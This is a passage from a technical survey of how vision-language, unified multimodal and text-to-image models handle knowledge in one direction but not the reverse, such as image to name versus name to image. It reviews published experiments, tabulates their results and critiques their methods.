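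A reversal curse between names and appearances would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive. The two models differed in what they had learned as well as in the direction of the question. The results for descriptions do not add support, because those models did almost as badly when both steps ran forward.

### Facts recalled from a name or a picture

In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) asked seven vision-language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4V, the same questions in two forms. One form named a thing, such as Stonehenge, and the other showed a picture of it instead. When they had to answer directly, the models were right on average 84.70% of the time with the written name and 42.05% with the picture.

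Missing knowledge cannot explain the difference, because the researchers kept a question only if the model could identify the picture and could answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They also dropped questions that the model could answer from a meaningless image, such as random pixels. These filters favor the written form, because the model had already answered every remaining question correctly with the name in view. The size of the gap is therefore less informative than its presence in all seven models. The gap appeared even in simple arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 98.66% to 31.28% when a picture of a handwritten digit replaced one of the numbers.

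The gap between questions with a picture and questions with a name does not show a failure of direction. *MC-MKE* (2024), a benchmark for editing multimodal models, splits a visual fact into a link from the image to the thing and a link from the thing to the fact. A question with a picture requires both links, while a question with the name requires only the second. Neither requires the model to use a link in reverse. A model can therefore have both links and still fail to combine them when it must answer immediately. This does not tell us whether a model that recognizes Stonehenge could describe it from its name.

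Measurements inside one of the LLaVA models support this explanation. When the model answered a picture question correctly, the answer's probability began to rise in earlier layers than when it failed. Ashok and colleagues suggest that in the failures, the picture produced too weak a signal to trigger recall of the fact.

More recent models also do worse when given a picture than when given a name. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues tested models on 1,090 culture-specific things, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument with a wooden body and a flaring bell. In one test, the models were given a thing's name, without a picture, and had to answer a question about its appearance. In another, they were shown a picture and had to name the thing. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest model tested from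 each family.

| Model | Appearance, from the name | Name, from a picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.3 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 55.7 | 36.3 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 47.3 | 25.7 |

These models seem to be better at describing a thing's appearance from its name than at naming it from an image, the opposite of what their training on images would suggest. But this comparison changes the modality as well as the direction. The questions about appearance came from Wikipedia, so a model could answer many of them by remembering text it had read. Between the 4B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, the appearance score rose from 39.5 to 55.7, while the naming score rose only from 34.6 to 36.3.

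*Finer* (2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5 named things more accurately from a written list of their visual features than from their pictures. Both tasks ask for the name, so direction cannot explain the difference. Gideoni and colleagues deliberately produced a related failure by leaving a concept out of the paired images and text used to join an image encoder to a language model. The combined model could not recognize the concept, even though both components had learned it. Much of the gap in GPT-5.2 therefore probably comes from difficulty linking pictures to words.

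### Arbitrary names for shapes

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, trained models on questions in both directions, though for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether models compare shapes better once the shapes have names. They generated squiggles and taught two small models, Qwen3-VL 2B and Gemma 3 4B, to call them by ordinary nouns such as "brick", human names such as "Mary", or random strings. The training combined five tasks:

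| Task | Example | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | What is this shape called? | Image to name |
| Choice | Which of the following: fork, cup, bell, arrow? | Image to name, with options |
| Yes/no | Is this a cup? | None, as the question supplies both |
| Comparison | Which object is the arrow, A or B? | Name to image, with two options |
| Description | Can you describe the shape called John? | Neither, judging by the sample answer |

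The sample answer for the description task explains that "John" comes from Latin but does not say what the squiggle looks like, so only the comparison task goes from a name to an image. Because the models practiced the comparison task in training, a correct answer would not show that they could reverse what they had learned.

In the final test, the models saw a marked squiggle in one picture and had to find it among four in another, where guessing would score 25%. Learning names raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 29.0% to between 62.8% and 86.0%, depending on the kind of name, and Gemma 3's from 30.5% to between 41.0% and 65.1%.

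In one example, Qwen3-VL's written reasoning shows how names helped. The model calls the marked squiggle a stack of bricks, names each of the four candidates, and chooses the one it also calls a stack of bricks. Every step goes from an image to a name. The model could answer "Which object is the arrow?" in the same way, without remembering what the arrow looks like.

### Why contrastive models train in both directions

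A contrastive model learns to match images with captions rather than to generate text. The best known, OpenAI's CLIP, uses one encoder to turn an image into a vector and another to turn a caption into a vector in the same space, then scores how well the two match. The score s_ij for image i and caption j is the same whether a user starts from the image or the caption.

Training still has to cover both directions, because a search depends on how a score compares with its competitors. In a batch of N matching pairs, the probabilities are:

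P(caption j | image i) = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_iN))

P(image i | caption j) = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_1j) + … + exp(s_Nj))

CLIP's training raises both probabilities for every true pair. Suppose it raised only the probability of the caption given the image. Adding the same amount to all of one image's scores would leave that probability unchanged, so training would not correct an image that matched every caption too well. These invented scores show the problem:

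| | "A red skateboard with blue wheels" | "A blue skateboard with red wheels" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the red skateboard | 5 | 4 |
| Picture of the blue skateboard | 6 | 8 |

Each picture gets the right caption, because the red skateboard scores 5 with its own caption and 4 with the other, while the blue one scores 8 with its own and 6 with the other. But a search for the red skateboard returns the blue one, because the red caption scores 6 with the blue picture and 5 with the red. Raising the probability of the image given the caption helps prevent this kind of error.

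CLIP nevertheless did much worse from text to image than from image to text on *BIVLC* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2024). This test has 2,933 sets of two images and two captions that differ in some detail, such as which parts of a skateboard are red. To score on a set from image to text, a model must choose the right caption for each image, and from text to image, the right image for each caption. Guessing scores 25% in either direction.

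| | Image to text | Text to image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.4 | 93.0 |
| CLIP | 75.8 | 52.4 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on more captioned photographs | 82.8 | 63.9 |
| VQAScore-XXL | 86.2 | 81.9 |

VQAScore-XXL, which combines a CLIP image encoder with a Flan-T5 language model, had a much smaller gap. People had none.

The reversal curse cannot explain CLIP's result. CLIP was given all the images and captions, so the test did not require recall, and it had been trained in both directions. A possible cause is the test images, since each set pairs a photograph with a generated image. If CLIP gave higher scores to one kind of image regardless of the caption, it would make errors like the one with the skateboards, and only its text-to-image score would suffer. Miranda and colleagues checked that a model cannot do well just by telling generated images from photographs, but a preference for one kind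 could still lower the score. They also found that training on deliberately similar images and captions improved CLIP in both directions.

Much simpler systems can also perform differently in the two directions, even when they use a single score for both. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) taught basic classifiers nonsense labels, such as "slithy", for groups of images. Classifiers that stored individual examples were better at finding an image for a label than those that stored only an average, but the two kinds were about equally good at labelling images. Both kinds learned from the same labelled images, so the gap depended on how they stored a category.

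Contrastive models still retrieve better than models that generate text, at least when the generative models haven't been trained specifically for retrieval. *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2025) attributes this gap to the dominance of text in the generative models' internal representations. Because the comparison is between kinds of model, it does not show whether going from image to name is harder than going from name to image.

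### Describing a learned thing from its name

A user who has taught a personal assistant to recognize a dog may later ask what the dog looks like, which requires the assistant to go from a name to an appearance. In *Yo'LLaVA*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2024) taught a version of LLaVA about particular people, pets and objects from a handful of photographs each. They warn that a model trained only to recognize a subject may be unable to describe it, so they also trained theirs on questions about the subject's appearance, without a photograph. For the recognition questions, the model receives both a name and a photograph and has to say whether the subject is in the photograph. A model trained only on those questions would never have practiced producing the name, so its failure to describe the subject would not quite be a failure to reverse a learned step from image to name.

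Models can learn to describe a subject from its name if they are trained on examples. After this training, the model of Nguyen and colleagues could answer questions about a subject's color or shape without seeing a photograph. In *Gate-and-Merge*, Ding and Yao (2026) trained their model on the same kind of conversations. Like adding reversed facts to a language model's training text, this method teaches the other direction but doesn't show whether the model could have inferred it.

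Nikandrou and colleagues came closest to a direct test with their editing experiments. They chose things that a model had failed to recognize, edited the model to name each one from a photograph, and then asked it what the thing looked like without showing a picture. The edits usually corrected the naming, but scores on the appearance questions stayed low with every editing method. A reversal curse between image and name would produce this result. However, the questions came from Wikipedia, so the photograph may not have shown the feature asked about, and a model may have known some answers from text before the edit.

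The table lists what each study trained and tested. "Options" means that the model could see the possible answers.

| Study | Trained | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Image to name, or text to name | Image to name and text to name |
| *Finer* | Nothing new | Image to name and text to name |
| Ashok and colleagues | Nothing new | Name to fact and image to fact |
| Shahgir and colleagues | Mostly image to name, some name to image | Image to image, with options |
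| Miranda and colleagues, on CLIP | Both directions | Both directions, with options |
| Vera | Labelled images | Both directions, with options |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Recognition, and name to appearance | Name to appearance in text |
| Nikandrou and colleagues, edits | Image to name | Name to appearance in text |

No published study appears to have trained a vision-language model only to name images and then tested whether it can choose the image that matches a name. No test of description from memory seems to use invented people or things, which would rule out text from earlier training as a source of answers.

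The people invented by Wen and colleagues would suit such a test. A tester could train a model to name them from photographs, then give it each name without a picture and ask for the person's hair color. The data has seven hair colors, so guessing would score about 14% if bald people are left out. Questions about sex or background would be too easy, because the model could infer the answers from the names. To check that the hair color questions are answerable, the tester could train a second model on text that puts each name before the description. If this second model did well, but the first named nearly everyone from photographs and scored only about 14% on hair color, that would be strong evidence of a reversal curse between images and names.

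## Models that both read and generate images

A unified multimodal model can both interpret and generate images. If it learned what Maya Holt looks like, it could draw her when given her name, which a vision-language model cannot do.

### How one model does both

Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and train it on images as well as text. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin et al., 2025) distinguishes three designs. Some models, such as Janus-Pro, represent an image as tokens and predict them one after another, as they do with text. The other two designs use diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture over several steps. In BAGEL, a single transformer handles both the text and the diffusion. In Qwen-Image, a separate diffusion network generates the picture from the language model's internal representation of the prompt.

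*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes the training of a model in which one transformer does everything. The model represents an image as a 16 × 16 grid of 256 vectors. On text, it learns to predict the next token as usual. For an image x, the researchers mix in random noise ε:

z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image). The model takes z and the caption as input and predicts x. To generate a new image, it starts from noise and takes 25 small steps, each towards its current prediction.

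A model can be trained on captioned pictures in both directions, writing the caption from the picture and drawing the picture from the caption. An experiment on reversal therefore has to train the model in only one direction on the facts it tests.

Reading and generating images may also share less in a "unified" model than the name suggests. According to *What Generation Knows* (2026), many of these models use separate encoders for reading and generating images, because reading depends on general meaning and generation on fine detail.

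Suppose researchers train a model only to draw people from their names. They can then ask three questions, which vary direction and modality separately:

| Question | Given | Answer | Change from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw Maya Holt | Name | Image | None |
| What color is Maya Holt's hair? | Name | Text | Modality |
| Who is the woman in this picture? | Image | Name | Direction |

This test is fairer than one with a model that answers only in text. If the model draws Maya Holt correctly, it has learned what she looks like, so a failure on the other two questions cannot be due to ignorance of her appearance.

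A failure to draw something is harder to interpret because, as *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) points out, unified models understand images more reliably than they generate them. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap with questions that a model can answer in text or with an image, such as by naming the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* or drawing him. BAGEL answered 88.2% of the general-knowledge questions correctly in text, 58.5% in images and 52.2% in both forms.

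If BAGEL's success at answering in words were unrelated to its success at drawing the answers, it would get both right 51.6% of the time, which is almost exactly its actual score. BAGEL was therefore about as likely to draw an answer correctly whether or not it gave the right answer in words. FLUX.1-dev, which only generates images, drew 57.1% of the answers correctly, about as well as BAGEL.

Learning to generate images does not seem to help models read them either. On most tasks in *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), unified models were worse at understanding images than their base vision-language models.

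### Film posters in pictures and in words

Sometimes, conversely, a model can draw something that it cannot accurately describe. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) used the ChatGPT website to ask GPT-5 to draw the US posters of nine famous films from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. They graded the drawings and descriptions against a list of requirements for each poster. On average, the drawings failed about 6% of the requirements and the descriptions failed 45%.

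About three-quarters of the errors in the descriptions were invented or incorrect details rather than omissions. On the poster of the second Harry Potter film, for example, Harry holds a sword. GPT-5's description gave him a wand and added four characters who aren't on the poster: Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix. The drawing included none of the four.

The way the researchers made the lists exaggerates the gap. When a description or a drawing included something that was not on the poster, they added its absence to the list as a requirement. Only the descriptions contained major inventions of this kind, so this method almost guaranteed that they would fail nearly all of these entries. Without these entries, the published counts from one grading run give error rates of about 36% for descriptions and 5% for drawings. The gap is still very large, and descriptions were worse for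 all nine posters.

The choice of material also favored drawing. Aerni and colleagues picked detailed posters that GPT-5 had memorized well, and when ChatGPT produced several versions, they kept the most accurate one. They left out Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok because neither could reproduce the posters. These choices suit a study of what a model can draw but not describe, but the 6% is therefore not a typical error rate for drawings. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's design, and the model may pass image requests to a separate network.

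Telling GPT-5 to visualize the poster before describing it did not solve the problem. But GPT-5 could not generate an image while reasoning, so this did not test whether a model would do better if it drew the poster, looked at the result and then described it.

### Invented faces and patterns

To control what the models had learned, Aerni and colleagues trained two open models, Janus-Pro and the smaller Harmon, to draw invented people from their names. The 600 portraits covered every combination of four eye colors, six hair colors, five hairstyles and five choices of accessory. The researchers assigned the names at random and changed only the weights of each system's language model, so everything the models learned was in the part that also writes text.

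Both models learned to draw the people accurately. But when asked about the same features in words, they were right only about a third as often, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. The questions were multiple-choice, and open-ended ones would probably have been harder.

Harmon is weak at text in general, which could explain part of its failure. But it did much better than chance when the researchers replaced the name with a description of the portrait, giving the features in German. So it could answer questions of this kind to some extent when the information was in the prompt.

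A second experiment tested whether the models had merely memorized whole pictures. It used 840 simple images, each with its own combination of shape, position, background color and background pattern. Every feature had a made-up name, such as "leamasifer" for a triangle. The researchers trained the models on 80% of the combinations and tested them on the rest.

Both models could draw most features correctly in combinations they had never seen, so they had learned which visual feature each word referred to. But they could not reliably translate the words into English. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its images, yet when asked which position a word referred to, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. When asked about shapes, it scored about 23%, compared with 14% for guessing.

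Aerni and colleagues warn that safety measures applied only to text may leave a model able to generate the corresponding images.

### The same name, a different kind of answer

A model that can draw a person but not describe them does not have the reversal curse in the strict sense, because both tasks start from the name. Aerni and colleagues call this failure modal aphasia and treat it as separate, but they think it has a similar cause. Web pages are more likely to show a film's title with its poster than with a written description of the poster, just as they are more likely to state some facts in one order than in the other.

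The experiment with invented faces supports this explanation. The models were trained to generate a portrait from a name but never to produce words such as "blue" or "headband" for that person. Coda-Forno and colleagues found the same need for training on backward questions in text.

Neither the study's main experiments nor its appendices test the true reversal, which would be to show the trained model a portrait and ask for the name. This test would need no new training, and it would show whether a model that can draw hundreds of invented people from their names can also recognize them.

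Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, tested the same change of modality with 350 invented facts that appeared only in training images. For example, the prompt "Generate an image of Arvenbrock's jersey" came with a picture of a jersey numbered 10. They later asked in text what number was on the jersey. The table gives the percentage of facts each model got right. Guessing would score 16% in text.

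| Model | In a picture | In text |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4 | 8.9 |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0 | 14.6 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1 | 20.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that some knowledge passes directly from images to language. The evidence is weak, since only SenseNova-U1 beat guessing, by four points. The failures are much clearer, with SenseNova-U1 drawing the right number 88% of the time but never giving it in text.

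They then added text questions about half of the invented things to the training data and tested the models on the other half. Average accuracy rose for BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 but fell for GLM-Omni. No model could give a number or a piece of writing that it had seen only in images. Training worked better when it included examples in which the model drew the thing, observed the picture and then answered, all in one response. This suggests that drawing can help a model connect a name with a description, although large gaps remained.

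### Facts taught as text and requested as pictures

A fact that a model learns as text can also fail to appear in its pictures. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited models to say, for example, that an apple is blue, then asked them for a picture of an apple without mentioning its color. They prepared 2,971 such edits, some about appearance and others about relations such as a person's occupation.

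In the best result, BLIP3o-4B gave the new answer in text 76.3% of the time after editing but showed it in only 18.5% of its images. The text test is lenient because it checks only the first token of the answer. Having the model write out the relevant fact before drawing improved the images for every combination of model and editing method, by up to 18.6 points. Measurements inside the models suggest that an edit strong enough to change a written answer is often too weak to change what the image generator draws.

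Here too the direction stays the same, from the apple to its color, but Niu and colleagues tested both directions. They invented ten characters, each with a sex, an age group, a hair color, a skin color, a favorite fruit and a favorite flower. Kaelorix, for instance, is a blond Caucasian boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers. They fine-tuned each model on 40 written questions and answers per character, and accepted the result only if the model could then answer every text question about the character's attributes.

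They then requested images. In forward requests, they gave a character's name and asked for a portrait or a picture of the character's favorite fruit or flower. In inverse requests, they described the character's attributes and asked for a portrait. The table gives the share of correct images.

| Model | Forward | Inverse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blip3o | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
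| Janus-Pro 7B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| BAGEL | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| BAGEL with step-by-step reasoning | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

Niu and colleagues interpret these results as the reversal curse, but the samples appear to be tiny. The overall scores fit about 30 forward images and 20 inverse ones per model. If so, Janus-Pro, which does not show the gap, got one image right in each direction. With so few images, none of the differences between directions is statistically significant on its own when the models don't use reasoning. With reasoning, BAGEL apparently got 19 of 30 forward images right and 3 of 20 inverse ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

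The gap between forward and inverse scores could still come from the scoring criteria. A portrait counts as correct only if skin color, hair color, sex and age all match, whereas a picture of a fruit or flower only has to show the right kind. All the inverse requests are for portraits, but only some of the forward ones are. If the 30 forward images were a portrait, a fruit and a flower for each character, BAGEL could have scored 19 without drawing any portrait correctly. A fair comparison would include only portraits, but the study does not report separate scores for them.

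BAGEL's score on the inverse test also points to a problem with portraits. Each copy of a model learned only two characters for this test, so a copy that could draw both and chose between them at random would be right about half the time. BAGEL was right far less often. Either it had trouble drawing the characters at all, or the description usually didn't lead it to draw either one.

If part of the gap is directional, that part may come from the ordinary reversal curse in text. Reasoning helps with a forward request because BAGEL can write that Kaelorix's favorite fruit is the strawberry and then draw a strawberry. For an inverse request, it would first have to recall Kaelorix from strawberries in writing, which is the backward direction. The failure would then occur before BAGEL started to draw.

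BAGEL also needed reasoning for prompts that required no recall. When a prompt gave the number of objects as a single calculation, such as 3 − 2, BAGEL drew the right number 7% of the time without reasoning and 60% with it. The low forward scores in the table therefore partly reflect a general difficulty in drawing anything that the prompt does not state directly.

Without reasoning, Blip3o did better than the other models. Niu and colleagues suggest that this is because it has extra vectors, called queries, that extract information from the language model for the image generator. They analyzed one example, a request for Kaelorix's favorite fruit. Words about the character became more probable in the middle queries, and words for strawberries became more probable in the last ones. This looks like a short chain of reasoning inside the network. But the scores suggest that Blip3o got 8 of 50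 images right and Qwen-Image got 4, so Blip3o's lead could easily be chance.

### Edits to one ability

Wang and colleagues' experiments on knowledge edits come closer to a reversal between images and names. They taught models to swap about 50 pairs of common objects, such as a boat and a car. To change understanding, they showed a model a picture of a boat and trained it to answer "car". To change generation, they gave it the word "boat" and trained it to draw a car.

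Each experiment trained a model only to read images or only to generate them, then tested it on both. If a model can use what it has learned in reverse, one that has learned to label a picture of a boat as a car should also draw a boat when asked for a car.

The edits hardly carried over between understanding and generation. Training on understanding raised BAGEL's accuracy on the new names to 0.62 and OmniGen2's to 0.56, but their drawings barely changed. Training on generation raised a third model's drawing score, Show-o's, to 0.89, with little effect on its understanding.

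A reversal curse between images and names could produce this result, but so could other causes, such as competition from the old names, which a model had learned from a great deal of data. To reduce this competition, Wang and colleagues also taught the models about 100 obscure landmarks, people and organisms that the models had failed to recognize or draw. The gap between the abilities was smaller for these, which suggests that the old names explain part of the result. The comparison is rough, however, because the researchers scored drawings of them by similarity to a reference picture, not as right or wrong.

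The result for BAGEL is also harder to interpret than the others. Training it on one ability alone destroyed the other, so the researchers mixed in BAGEL's standard training data for both, which could have reinforced the original names.

Reversing the link also changes which parts of the model produce the answer, so a failure may not be due to direction. An edit to the path that leads to words may not reach the path that leads to pictures, as when the edits of Gao and colleagues changed text but not images. To separate the causes, a tester could edit a model to draw a car for the word "boat", then ask it to describe a boat in text and to name a picture of a car. If the description changed but the name did not, direction would be the more likely cause.

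### Concepts missing from one kind of training

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* avoids prior knowledge altogether by removing a concept from part of the training data. The researchers generated about a million simple scenes containing objects such as cubes and spheres. The model practiced generation by drawing each scene from a caption, and understanding by writing the caption or answering questions about the picture.

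In one run, they removed every scene with a yellow object from the generation data but kept yellow in the understanding data, then asked the model to draw yellow objects. In the opposite run, they removed yellow from the understanding data and asked the model to name the color. They repeated this for other concepts, with 100 test items for each, and compared the results with models that had never encountered the concept in either dataset.

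| Type of concept | Example | Understanding to generation | Generation to understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Yellow | No transfer | No transfer |
| Shape | Sphere | No transfer | No transfer |
| Spatial relation | In front and to the left | Partial | No clear transfer |
| Size | Large | Partial | No clear transfer |
| Count | Four or more objects | Partial | Slight |

The results for color and shape resemble the reversal curse. Learning to say "yellow" when shown a yellow object did not enable a model to draw one from the word, or vice versa.

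But the first of these failures may have a simpler cause. The researchers removed all the yellow objects from the generation data, so the model was never trained to produce yellow from any prompt. It might have learned what "yellow" means and still been unable to draw it. For spatial relations, the model had already drawn all the objects and only had to arrange them in a new way. This could be why relations, size and count transferred in part. A stricter test would keep yellow objects in the generation data but leave their color out of the captions, so that the model could draw yellow but had never done so from the word.

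The researchers also tested whether the one-sided training made the other skill easier to learn later. They continued training the models for 2,000 steps on data that included the missing color or shape, and tested them every 200 steps. Models that had already drawn a color or shape learned to recognize it much faster than models that had never encountered it. Their accuracy, averaged over this period, was 0.133 to 0.273 higher, depending on the concept. Learning to recognize a color first did not help models learn to draw it, and learning to recognize a shape first helped only slightly.

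So a model that fails completely in the untrained direction may still have learned something that makes that direction easier to learn later. The 2023 experiments on invented celebrities tested for partial learning only by measuring the probabilities of the names. They could have missed this effect, which would appear only if the researchers then taught the models the reversed facts.

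## Text-to-image models and reversed roles

Given the prompt "a mouse chasing a cat", many image generators draw the cat chasing the mouse. They can draw both animals and a chase, but they give the animals the wrong roles. The prompt specifies who chases whom, whereas a model asked to draw an invented person by name must recall what that person looks like.

### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image model has two main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors, one for each token, and an image model, usually a diffusion model, draws the picture from them. Either part can lose the word order.

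Many older text-to-image systems use the text encoder from CLIP, in which each token draws only on the tokens before it, as *STEDiff* (2026) explains. The vector for "mouse" is therefore the same in "a mouse chasing a cat" as in "a mouse eating cheese". Only the vectors for later tokens can encode that the mouse is the chaser, and CLIP is largely insensitive to word order anyway.

Newer image models rely less on the text encoder to work out how the words in a prompt relate to each other. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each word's vector with its average over unrelated sentences that had the word in the same position. The new vectors kept the word's meaning and position but held no information about the rest of the prompt. With three recent models, including FLUX.2, the new images were usually at least as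 good as the originals in 65% or more of comparisons. With the older SDXL, they matched the originals only 4% of the time. The three recent models could still tell "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box".

In newer models, the word order usually reaches the image model, which then has to infer the roles from it. This step can also fail. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, found that the text encoders of two models, PixArt and Kolors, distinguished between reordered sentences, but that the difference did not carry over to the images.

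### Common roles and rare ones

To measure the preference for familiar roles, Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built a test called RoleBench. It covers ten actions, each with a common pair of roles and the reverse. These are four of them:

| Action | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing | Cat chasing mouse | Mouse chasing cat |
| Riding | Astronaut riding horse | Horse riding astronaut |
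| Feeding | Woman feeding baby | Baby feeding woman |
| Carrying | Fireman carrying scientist | Scientist carrying fireman |

They define "common" by frequency in the training data, but they chose the pairs by stereotype. Pictures of firemen carrying scientists may not greatly outnumber pictures of scientists carrying firemen. Some of the rare scenes are also physically awkward, so a model could fail to draw a horse riding an astronaut even if it has no bias toward the usual roles.

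The direction score, β, uses VQAScore, an automatic rating of how well an image fits a text:

β = score with the roles reversed − score with the roles as requested

If β is positive, the image fits the reversed prompt better than the one the model received. The table gives the averages in percentage points. The last column is the absolute value of the sum of the two β values.

| Model | β, common roles | β, rare roles | Effect of swapping the roles |
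|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | −26.3 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | −29.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | −33.6 | 20.9 | 12.7 |
| AuraFlow2 | −23.6 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| DALL-E 3 | −27.7 | 16.0 | 11.7 |

All five models leaned towards the common scene when asked for the rare one. But β correlated with human ratings at only 0.49 on a sample of DALL-E 3 images. The rating model may itself be biased towards "cat chasing mouse", whatever the picture shows.

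The last column avoids this problem, because a fixed preference in the rating model raises one β as much as it lowers the other. If an image model drew the same pictures for both prompts, its value in this column would be zero. SDXL's value is close to zero, while the other four models' pictures reflect the roles to some extent.

Malakouti and Kovashka argue that models fail because the common scene is abundant, not just because the rare one is scarce. Their main evidence is that models which fail on "mouse chasing cat" can draw "mouse chasing boy". Pictures of a mouse chasing a boy are also rare, but so are pictures of a boy chasing a mouse, so no familiar scene competes. SDXL's scores also support this. Swapping the roles had an effect of 8.3 points on pairs like this, compared with 3.2 on the main test. The prompts for these pairs were also more detailed, but that is unlikely to be the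 reason, since detailed prompts made SDXL worse on the rare scenes.

### Training on intermediate pairs

If this explanation is right, a model might learn the rare scene without being shown it. For "mouse chasing cat", Malakouti and Kovashka had GPT-4o propose scenes that keep one animal in its role and replace the other. "Mouse chasing boy" and "mouse chasing cheese" keep the mouse as the chaser, while "dog chasing cat" and "boy chasing cat" keep the cat as the target. DALL-E 3 drew the scenes, and the researchers discarded any image that matched the reversed prompt better than its own. They then fine-tuned SDXL on the remaining images, training a separate copy for each action.

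| | SDXL | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rare roles: fit to the prompt | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| Rare roles: fit to the reversed prompt | 79.7 | 65.8 |
| Rare roles: β | 23.1 | 7.9 |
| Common roles: fit to the prompt | 84.0 | 79.9 |
| Common roles: β | −26.3 | −16.9 |
| Effect of swapping the roles | 3.2 | 9.0 |

β fell from 23.1 to 7.9 mainly because the images fit the common prompt less well. They fit the rare prompt hardly any better than before. The same shift occurred when the prompt described the common scene, so much of the improvement in β came from a general move away from that scene. The effect of swapping the roles rose by 5.8 points, which is a better estimate of how much more the prompt influenced the images.

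Human raters were more favorable to the retrained model. They compared each model's highest-scoring images and preferred the retrained model's to SDXL's in 69% of cases and to DALL-E 3's in 73%.

Fine-tuning SDXL directly on DALL-E 3's images of the common and rare scenes lowered β only to 14.7. This was a poor test of direct training because DALL-E 3 often draws the common scene for both prompts, so many images labelled as rare showed the wrong roles.

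Training on the intermediate pairs, such as "mouse chasing cheese", also made the model worse at keeping the roles straight in their reversals, such as "cheese chasing mouse", where β rose from −0.6 to 4.9. The comparison is rough because the original SDXL received more detailed prompts, but it suggests that training in one direction can bias a model against the other.

The model did not learn a general rule about roles. Training a single copy on six actions reduced β for rare scenes with those actions from 19.5 to 1.4, but β for feeding and kissing, which were not in the training data, fell only from 38.3 to 36.4.

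### Cats, dogs and bulls in 2024

The earlier study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested whether changing a prompt's word order affects the image only when it also changes the meaning. Each item has three sentences. In one item, the first sentence is "An old person kisses a young person". The second, "A young person kisses an old person", reverses the roles, and the third, "A young person is kissed by an old person", keeps them.

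Let S(T, I) be a rating of how well image I fits text T, from 0 to 1. For two sentences T₁ and T₂ and the images I₁ and I₂ that a model draws from them, the change in the images is:

γ = |S(T₁, I₂) − S(T₁, I₁)| + |S(T₂, I₂) − S(T₂, I₁)|

The final score is γ for the reordering that changes the meaning minus γ for the reordering that preserves it. An ideal model would score close to 1. The best of the 13 models, CogView3-Plus and Ideogram 2, scored about 0.2. Ideogram 2 did worse on relations (0.07) than on attributes such as color (0.19).

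A smaller test in the same study is easier to interpret. The researchers generated 30 images each for "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog", both of which happen in real life. A correct image had to show both animals running in the same direction, with the chaser behind and clearly in pursuit. The researchers sorted the errors into five types: a missing animal, no interaction, the wrong interaction, running in the wrong direction, and reversed roles. Two of these types did not occur in this test.

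| Model | Prompt | Correct | Reversed roles | No interaction | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | Dog chasing cat | 21 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| DALL-E 3 | Cat chasing dog | 4 | 9 | 17 | 0 |
| CogView3-Plus | Dog chasing cat | 8 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| CogView3-Plus | Cat chasing dog | 0 | 18 | 12 | 0 |

The difference between directions is too large to be chance for either model. But most of DALL-E 3's failed images of the cat chasing the dog showed no chase, so a low score in the rare direction does not always mean that the model swapped the roles.

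Zhu, Sun and colleagues then asked whether unbalanced training data was the cause. They fine-tuned SDXL on 80 images of dogs chasing cats and 80 of cats chasing dogs, and tested it on pairs that were not in the fine-tuning data. The table gives the number of images out of 30.

| Prompt | Correct, before | Correct, after | Reversed, before | Reversed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse chasing cat | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
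| Cat chasing mouse | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Bull chasing man | 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Man chasing bull | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

They conclude that the model's main problem is understanding relations, rather than imbalance in the data. The experiment shows that a few balanced examples of one pair do not teach a model to assign roles in general. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because 160 images cannot undo the imbalance in a vastly larger pretraining set.

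In another run, they trained SDXL on 40 images of cats chasing mice and 40 of mice chasing cats. Designers had edited most of the images of mice chasing cats to show the right roles. Correct images of the mouse chasing the cat rose from 0 to 10 out of 30, so the model could learn the rare scene from accurate pictures. It still did badly on pairs that were not in these training images, such as a hippo and an elephant.

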